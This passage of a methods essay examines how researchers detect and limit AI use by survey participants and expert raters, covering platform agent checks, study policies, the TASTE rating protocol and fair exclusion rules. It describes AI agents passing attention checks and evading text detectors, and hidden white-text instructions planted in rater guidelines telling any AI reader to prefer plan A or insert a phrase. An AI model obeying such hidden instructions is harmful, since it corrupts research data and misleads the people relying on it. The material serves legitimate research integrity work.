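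The company that makes the best-performing check ran the comparison, but the results for the other methods are useful to researchers who can't use that check. Mouse tracking did well, though Gordon warns that its thresholds need adjusting for each survey. The agents passed attention checks 68% of the time, compared with 99.8% in Westwood's experiment, but here they had to work through an actual survey page and answer different questions.

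Prolific reports a false-positive rate of 0.6% and a precision of 98.7% for the free-text check. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and it depends on how much AI text the test contained. Gordon's article gives neither the amount of AI text nor the detection rate. The two published figures imply that the check caught only about 46% of the AI answers if half the test answers involved AI, and about 91% if a third did. At those detection rates, between 43% and 61% of flags would be correct in a study where only 1% of answers involved AI.

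Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* promises researchers double the cost, in credits, of any submission that its agent check flags. This covers agents that get past the company's identity checks, but not those that also get past the agent check. The guarantee applies only to studies on certain survey tools, so a team that built its own rating page may not qualify.

Other platforms use similar methods. CloudResearch requires people on its Connect platform to show government ID and a matching selfie before they can take surveys, and it analyses their devices, typing, mouse movements and session recordings. According to Gordon, it too has reported catching every AI agent it tested and correctly identifying more than 99% of people.

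Identity checks make it hard to open hundreds of false accounts, but they do much less to stop a genuine account holder who passes the selfie check and starts using an agent months later. Westwood similarly points out that an identity check at the start of a survey can't guarantee that the same person finishes it.

There seem to be no published independent tests of Prolific's or CloudResearch's checks. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues used their own methods to test participants on these platforms. Their results suggest that Prolific's participants are mostly human, but don't show how much its automated checks contribute to that.

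Researchers who can't use a platform's checks might turn to a text detector. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors easily caught simple AI use but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent. Combining several behavioral signs raised the average AUC by 0.14 over the best detector, but targeted instructions could remove individual signs.

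### Why few agents can mean plenty of pasting

A low rate of agents is weak evidence that few people paste from a chatbot. Someone who asks ChatGPT which of two answers is better has a genuine account, uses an ordinary browser, and moves the mouse like anyone else, so they would probably pass a check for agents.

Xu and Malkin found no agents among the 250 participants in their drone survey, but they suspected chatbot use by 8% of those who took the basic version on Prolific and about 80% of those who took it on Mechanical Turk. The absence of agents is unsurprising because they collected their data in mid-2025, before browser agents were widely available. Still, the results show that chatbot use can be much more common than agent use.

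In their audit, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues found signs that people were using AI to improve their answers, particularly to open-ended or difficult questions. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues warn that the tests in their audit may miss people who do this.

Prolific's free-text check is meant for these people, but it covers only some of their AI use. In the ChatGPT histories that Sehgal and colleagues matched to Prolific submissions, 57.5% of the AI-assisted submissions involved free-form text. The other 42.5% contained nothing that a free-text check could examine. In a rating study that collects only labels, a rater could ask a chatbot about every item and click its choice without triggering either of Prolific's checks.

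## Rules, supervision and the handling of suspect ratings

Platform checks are little help to a researcher who recruits a dozen experts by email. The researcher must decide what AI use to allow, how closely to supervise the raters, and what to do with a rating that seems to come from an AI. Published studies with expert raters offer few examples to follow, because several don't mention AI use by their raters.

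### What published studies forbid and check

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* seems to describe the most elaborate published precautions for expert raters. The researchers added them after they caught an annotator using AI in a pilot. In the main study, 25 machine learning experts compared 100 pairs of AI-generated research plans. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each judgement. The guidelines warned them that the researchers knew how AI models judged these plans, would easily notice AI use, and would have to remove the annotations.

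The guidelines also contained instructions in white text. One asked for the phrase "light-weight to create" in the written justification. Others told any AI model reading them to prefer plan A on two criteria, and to sometimes give a score of 1 when rating the quality of a grading criterion. These instructions were only in the guidelines, so they could not catch an annotator who pasted just the two plans into a chatbot and asked which was better.

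The phrase is good evidence of AI use when it appears, but the instruction to prefer A is much less useful. An honest expert will often prefer A too, so a single vote for A doesn't show that a rater used AI. If a model followed the instruction and no one noticed, the trap itself would have altered the data. The paper's account of the traps doesn't give the number of annotators they caught.

Other researchers seem to have relied on instructions alone. For *PAM* (2025), a study of filters that check whether AI answers comply with a policy, experienced annotators scored answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers explicitly told them not to use language models or automated tools.

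Crowd workers can face closer checks than experts. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), crowd workers labelled posts about well-being under a ban on AI, and software blocked browser agents and flagged anyone who copied the text of a post. The researchers excluded the flagged annotations. Copying a post can be innocent, for example when someone looks up a slang term, but an honest worker loses only the flagged annotation. The researchers separately excluded a worker's annotations for inattention if the worker failed two of the three attention checks in a set of 30 posts.

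Some studies describe their experts in detail but mention no rule on AI use. *LMR-BENCH* (2025), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce research code, recruited 30 specialists and lists the doctorates, publications and reviewing experience that qualified them. Each had to justify every score briefly in writing, and an evaluation took about ten minutes. The account of their work does not mention whether they could use a chatbot for this.

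In *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 12 machine learning researchers judged whether 327 research proposals were methodologically sound. The paper's description of their work includes no rule or check on AI use, and only one expert judged each proposal. The results are still evidence against widespread copying from AI. The experts called about three quarters of the proposals unsound, while the study's 12 AI models, given an ordinary prompt, approved 65% of those same proposals on average. If many experts had copied such models, they would have approved far more. This doesn't rule out copying by one or two experts, or by someone who asked a chatbot to be harsh.

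A study may have had a rule on AI use that its paper doesn't mention, such as a ban that the researchers emailed to raters. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent papers in which people evaluated long AI-written texts, and checked each paper for 20 items that a reader would need to repeat the evaluation. Only about half the papers included the guidelines given to raters, even though the team gave credit for any information at all. The items described in the study's main text include recruitment, pay, quality control and data filtering, but none concerns AI use by raters. A paper could apparently report every item and still leave readers unsure whether raters had used AI.

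Studies that measure human performance for comparison with AI have the same gap. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, rightly asks developers to describe the resources that human participants had, such as internet access or biological design tools. But internet access now includes access to chatbots. Unless a developer states whether participants could use one, readers can't tell whether the model is being compared with people or with people assisted by another model.

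### TASTE, a protocol with discussion

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, give an unusually full account of how they collected expert ratings. They wanted to test whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, so they needed reliable human judgements of such proposals. Ten safety researchers, with between six months' and four years' experience, rated 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in answer to 45 questions. The procedure was as follows:

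1. Four researchers worked alone on each question. They scored its three proposals from 1 to 5, wrote notes, and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for five questions, or about six minutes per proposal.
2. The four split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements, with 60 minutes for five questions.
3. Each researcher revised their own ratings.
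4. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion.

Before discussion, agreement with the other pair was 53%, counting ratings of any confidence. After discussion, it was 68%, counting only strongly confident ratings. Guessing would give 50%. The 15-point improvement combines the effects of discussion and of excluding less confident ratings, which the full results separate.

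| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement rose only among strongly confident ratings, by nine points, which could easily be chance with about 70 comparisons before discussion and 60 after. Baig and colleagues also tried averaging the two partners' original scores without discussion, which gave 57% agreement. They conclude that discussion adds information that averaging doesn't. That may be true, but the averaged figure is based on only 44 comparisons.

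The finished benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores. Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time, while the best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of them.

The instructions to the ten researchers contain no rule on their own use of AI. The paper's AI use statement covers only how Baig and colleagues used AI to generate proposals, write code and edit text. Nothing suggests that any of the ten used an AI's judgement in place of their own. Most models did no better than chance on the benchmark, which would be surprising if many of the labels had come from one of them.

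A rule would still have been worthwhile, because one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels. If that person had relied on a chatbot, it would have affected two fifths of the benchmark. Keeping only confident ratings does not protect against AI use either. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions felt more confident than those who worked unaided.

### Could a discussion expose a borrowed judgement?

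Baig and colleagues added the discussion to reduce noise, such as errors from misreading a proposal. Having to defend a rating aloud might also reveal that it came from a chatbot. Raters who formed their own view can usually point to the passage that led to it and say what would change their mind. A rater who copied a chatbot's verdict has only the reasons the chatbot gave, and a partner may well ask a question those reasons don't answer.

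In one recorded disagreement between partners, a researcher ranked a proposal first because it was a simple and necessary first step, and added that she hadn't seen any papers on it. Her partner found it unoriginal and preferred another proposal, citing research by someone he named. Neither changed their ranking. Both drew on what they knew of the field, which Zou and colleagues found that human reviewers do far more often than AI.

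There seems to be no test of whether discussion exposes judgements borrowed from AI, and it may not do so reliably, because it often exposes mistakes by honest experts too. Of the 129 disagreements that Baig and colleagues analysed, 17% arose mainly because someone had misread the proposal, and another 9% because someone didn't know of earlier work. A partner who treated every such lapse as a sign of AI use would accuse many innocent people, especially those who argue poorly in a second language.

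A careful rater who cheated could also read the chatbot's reasons before the discussion, or ask it for new ones during a video call. Because the pairs discussed only their disagreements, two raters who had copied the same chatbot would have had few ratings to defend.

Discussion between raters could even spread a model's influence. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, reading a model's rationale changed people's ratings, and a rationale repeated by a respected colleague may be at least as persuasive. A rater who did not use AI might then change a good rating to match one that came from a model. Researchers who use discussion should therefore keep the original ratings and report them alongside the revised ones.

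A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether raters can tell when a partner's views came from a model. Researchers would give some raters a model's verdict and reasons on randomly chosen items and ask them to defend these as their own. Their partners would then guess which views were borrowed, and the guesses would give a detection rate and a false-positive rate.

### Forbid AI, allow some uses, or allow it freely

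Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers about AI use by crowd workers and sorted their views into three policies. Of the 120 who answered the question, 14 would never accept it, 61 would accept it for some purposes, and 40 described studies in which workers could use AI freely. Nearly all of those 40 were thinking of research on AI use itself rather than ordinary rating work.

The best argument for banning AI use is that if a model's answers were good enough, researchers could get them directly and would not need to pay people. A ban suits studies of attitudes, personal experience, or differences between groups. In rating work, it suits judgements of taste and preference, and labels that will serve as the human standard for testing a model. However, a ban is hard to enforce. Velutharambath and colleagues advise researchers to assume that some people will break it and to add practical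 obstacles. Such obstacles reduced AI use in experiments from 2023. A total ban also prevents raters with weak English from getting help to express a good judgement.

Researchers can allow some uses of AI and require raters to disclose them. This policy suits tasks with checkable answers and tasks in which people verify a model's draft. One respondent thought that AI could reduce workers' mental load and let them check more thoroughly. Raters who may use AI openly also have less reason to hide it. The instructions should give examples of permitted and forbidden uses, and raters should report which tool they used, for what, and how much they relied on it. The researcher can then compare results between raters who had different amounts of help. Under this policy, records of pasting serve as background for the analysis instead of grounds for exclusion.

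Disclosure works only if raters are honest, and many of the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study did not admit to using AI. Raters may also disagree about what counts as polishing. A rating form can make the rule clearer by asking for the label first, locking it, and only then letting the rater use a tool to correct the rationale. A rater who consulted a chatbot before choosing the label could not then easily claim to have misunderstood the rule.

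Raters should be allowed to use AI freely when the study is about how people work with AI, for example how they write prompts or whether they notice a model's mistakes. A ban would remove the behavior being studied. The ratings measure people and models working together, so other researchers should not reuse them as a purely human standard.

A study can apply different AI policies to different parts of the work. If people's preferences are the data and the rationales only help the researcher find careless raters, it makes sense to forbid AI for the preferences and allow it for correcting grammar in the rationales. If the researcher will analyse the rationales to study how people reason, the ban should cover both.

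### Small groups, live sessions and follow-up questions

Researchers who can't enforce a ban on AI use remotely can use in-house raters instead. One respondent to the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues preferred a small in-house group whose answers they regularly spot-checked. A small group is easier to train, and its members could lose a working relationship if they were caught using AI. But each member has more influence on the result, and colleagues from the same laboratory may hold the same opinions.

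In a live session, raters work in a room with a researcher or share their screens on a call. This makes it awkward to open a chatbot, though on a call the researcher won't see a phone beside the keyboard. Being watched may also make raters more cautious or more eager to please. Researchers can compromise by holding live sessions for a random sample of the items and comparing those ratings with those the same people made alone. A large difference would justify a closer look, though supervision itself could have caused it.

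Supervising the solo ratings in TASTE took about 54 hours of researchers' time in total if everyone used the full allowance, and supervising the discussions took another 36. That much supervision is practical for ten experts but not for hundreds of raters.

A cheaper check is to ask the rater a follow-up question about something the rationale didn't mention. In the paracetamol example, a rater who chose answer A as the safer one could explain what would have to change in answer B to make it equally safe. Researchers should ask within a day or so of the rating, before an honest rater forgets the item, and they should ask every rater, so that being questioned doesn't imply suspicion.

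Asking raters about a few random items is a good way to find heavy AI use but often misses occasional use. Suppose each person rates 40 items and the researcher asks about four of them. If a rater copied 20 of the 40 from a chatbot, there is a 95% chance that at least one question concerns a copied item. If the rater copied only four, the chance is 36%. Even when a question does concern a copied item, the rater may answer it well.

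Velutharambath and colleagues also suggest limiting a study to phones, where switching between a survey and a chatbot is more awkward. They acknowledge that this advantage may disappear as phones get built-in AI assistants. A phone-only study would be impractical for experts who have to read long documents.

### Pay and task length

Fair pay is often recommended, but there is little evidence that it reduces AI use. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, two respondents thought AI use was less common when tasks were fairly paid, meaningful, or possible to finish in the time allowed. There are other good reasons to pay people fairly, and Baig and colleagues paid their ten researchers at professional rates.

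The method of payment may matter as much as the amount. Paying raters for their time instead of per item removes the incentive to hurry, but a rater who finds the work dull can still have a chatbot do it and spend the time on something else.

Raters save less time by using a chatbot when tasks are short. An expert with 45 minutes to compare two research plans could save nearly all of it by copying a chatbot's verdict, while someone judging two short answers might save a few seconds. Many respondents recommended tasks that are short, meaningful and engaging. But cutting a long job into 200 short ones doesn't make it engaging, and boredom by the fiftieth item gives raters another reason to stop thinking. Fewer items per person and regular breaks probably help more than shorter items alone. With fewer items per person, however, researchers need more raters and have fewer ratings from each one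 in which to spot a pattern.

### Treating suspected raters fairly

Because most flags may be wrong when AI use is rare, researchers need a procedure that does limited harm to an innocent rater.

Researchers should decide the exclusion rule before seeing the results. The rule should state which signs of AI use count, how many are enough, and whether to remove only the suspect rating or all of the rater's work. Whoever applies it should not know which system a rating favours. Otherwise, a researcher who hopes that system A wins can find reasons to doubt ratings that favour system B.

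*Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of car adverts with labels for each car's features, shows how such a rule can fail. Its registered rule flagged annotators only if they agreed poorly with both an AI model's labels and other annotators' labels. Few items had labels from several people, so the rule flagged none of the 44 annotator accounts. The researchers then removed two accounts for disagreeing with the model alone. The two scored 0.03 and 0.23 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.64 between people. A manual check supported the decision, finding that both had misread the task, for example by matching the word "Alarm" to a power socket.

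The researchers reported this departure from their rule, and it affected only 30 of 5,440 records. But they replaced those 30 human annotations with the model's own, and agreement between people and the model rose from 0.687 to 0.693. Removing people because they disagree with a model generally raises agreement. As a screening method, it would also miss anyone who copied the model, because their ratings would match the model's most closely. Testing the original rule on pilot data would probably have shown that it could hardly ever flag anyone.

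The next safeguard is to give the suspected rater a chance to reply. Of the 44 researchers in the survey who had seen AI-written responses, only seven had confronted the workers about them. A fair approach is to name the ratings in question, ask the rater how they produced them, and accept drafts or an edit history as evidence. Researchers can ask an open question first and then disclose only the record that applies to that rater, such as a log of a 60-word paste, to avoid teaching raters which signs to hide. Someone who did not raise the suspicion should make the decision.

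Researchers can leave a rating out of the analysis on reasonable suspicion, but they need much stronger evidence to withhold a rater's fee or report the rater to a platform that may ban them. Many studies can pay everyone who finishes and accept that they will pay for a few bad ratings.

### When exclusions change the result

Velutharambath and colleagues recommend reporting results both before and after removing suspect responses. In an invented study of two systems, 116 of 200 ratings (58%) favour system A. The 95% confidence interval is about 51% to 65%, so A seems to be ahead. The researcher then removes 30 ratings that meet a rule for suspect responses, 24 of which favour A. Of the remaining 170 ratings, 92 (54%) favour A, and the confidence interval now includes 50%.

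| Ratings included | For A | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 116 | 58% | 51–65% |
| Without the 30 suspect ratings | 92 | 54% | 47–61% |

The second result is no longer clearly different from an even split, mainly because 80% of the suspect ratings favoured A, compared with 54% of the rest. The smaller sample alone would not have had this effect, since 58% of 170 ratings would still have been a clear lead.

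A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it has at least two possible explanations. Raters may have copied their answers from a chatbot that tends to rate A's style higher, in which case the 54% is closer to what people think. Or people who like A may tend to write the long, polished rationales that get flagged, in which case removing their ratings has biased the result against A.

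Knowing the method's accuracy narrows the range of possible results. If 18 of the 30 flags were correct, the other 12 removed ratings were honest. At least six of those 12 must favour A, because only six of the suspect ratings favoured B. Putting the 12 back would give A between 98 and 104 of 182 ratings, or 54% to 57%. Neither percentage differs significantly from an even split at the 5% level, although the higher one comes close.

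These calculations treat the ratings as independent. If the 30 suspect ratings came from only two or three people, the uncertainty is greater, and the researcher should also report the result with all of those people's ratings removed. A reader who has both results, the exclusion rule, and the number of raters affected can judge how much the conclusion depends on the exclusions. A reader who has only one of the two percentages would conclude either that people prefer A or that they have no clear preference, without knowing that the answer depended on 30 suspect ratings.
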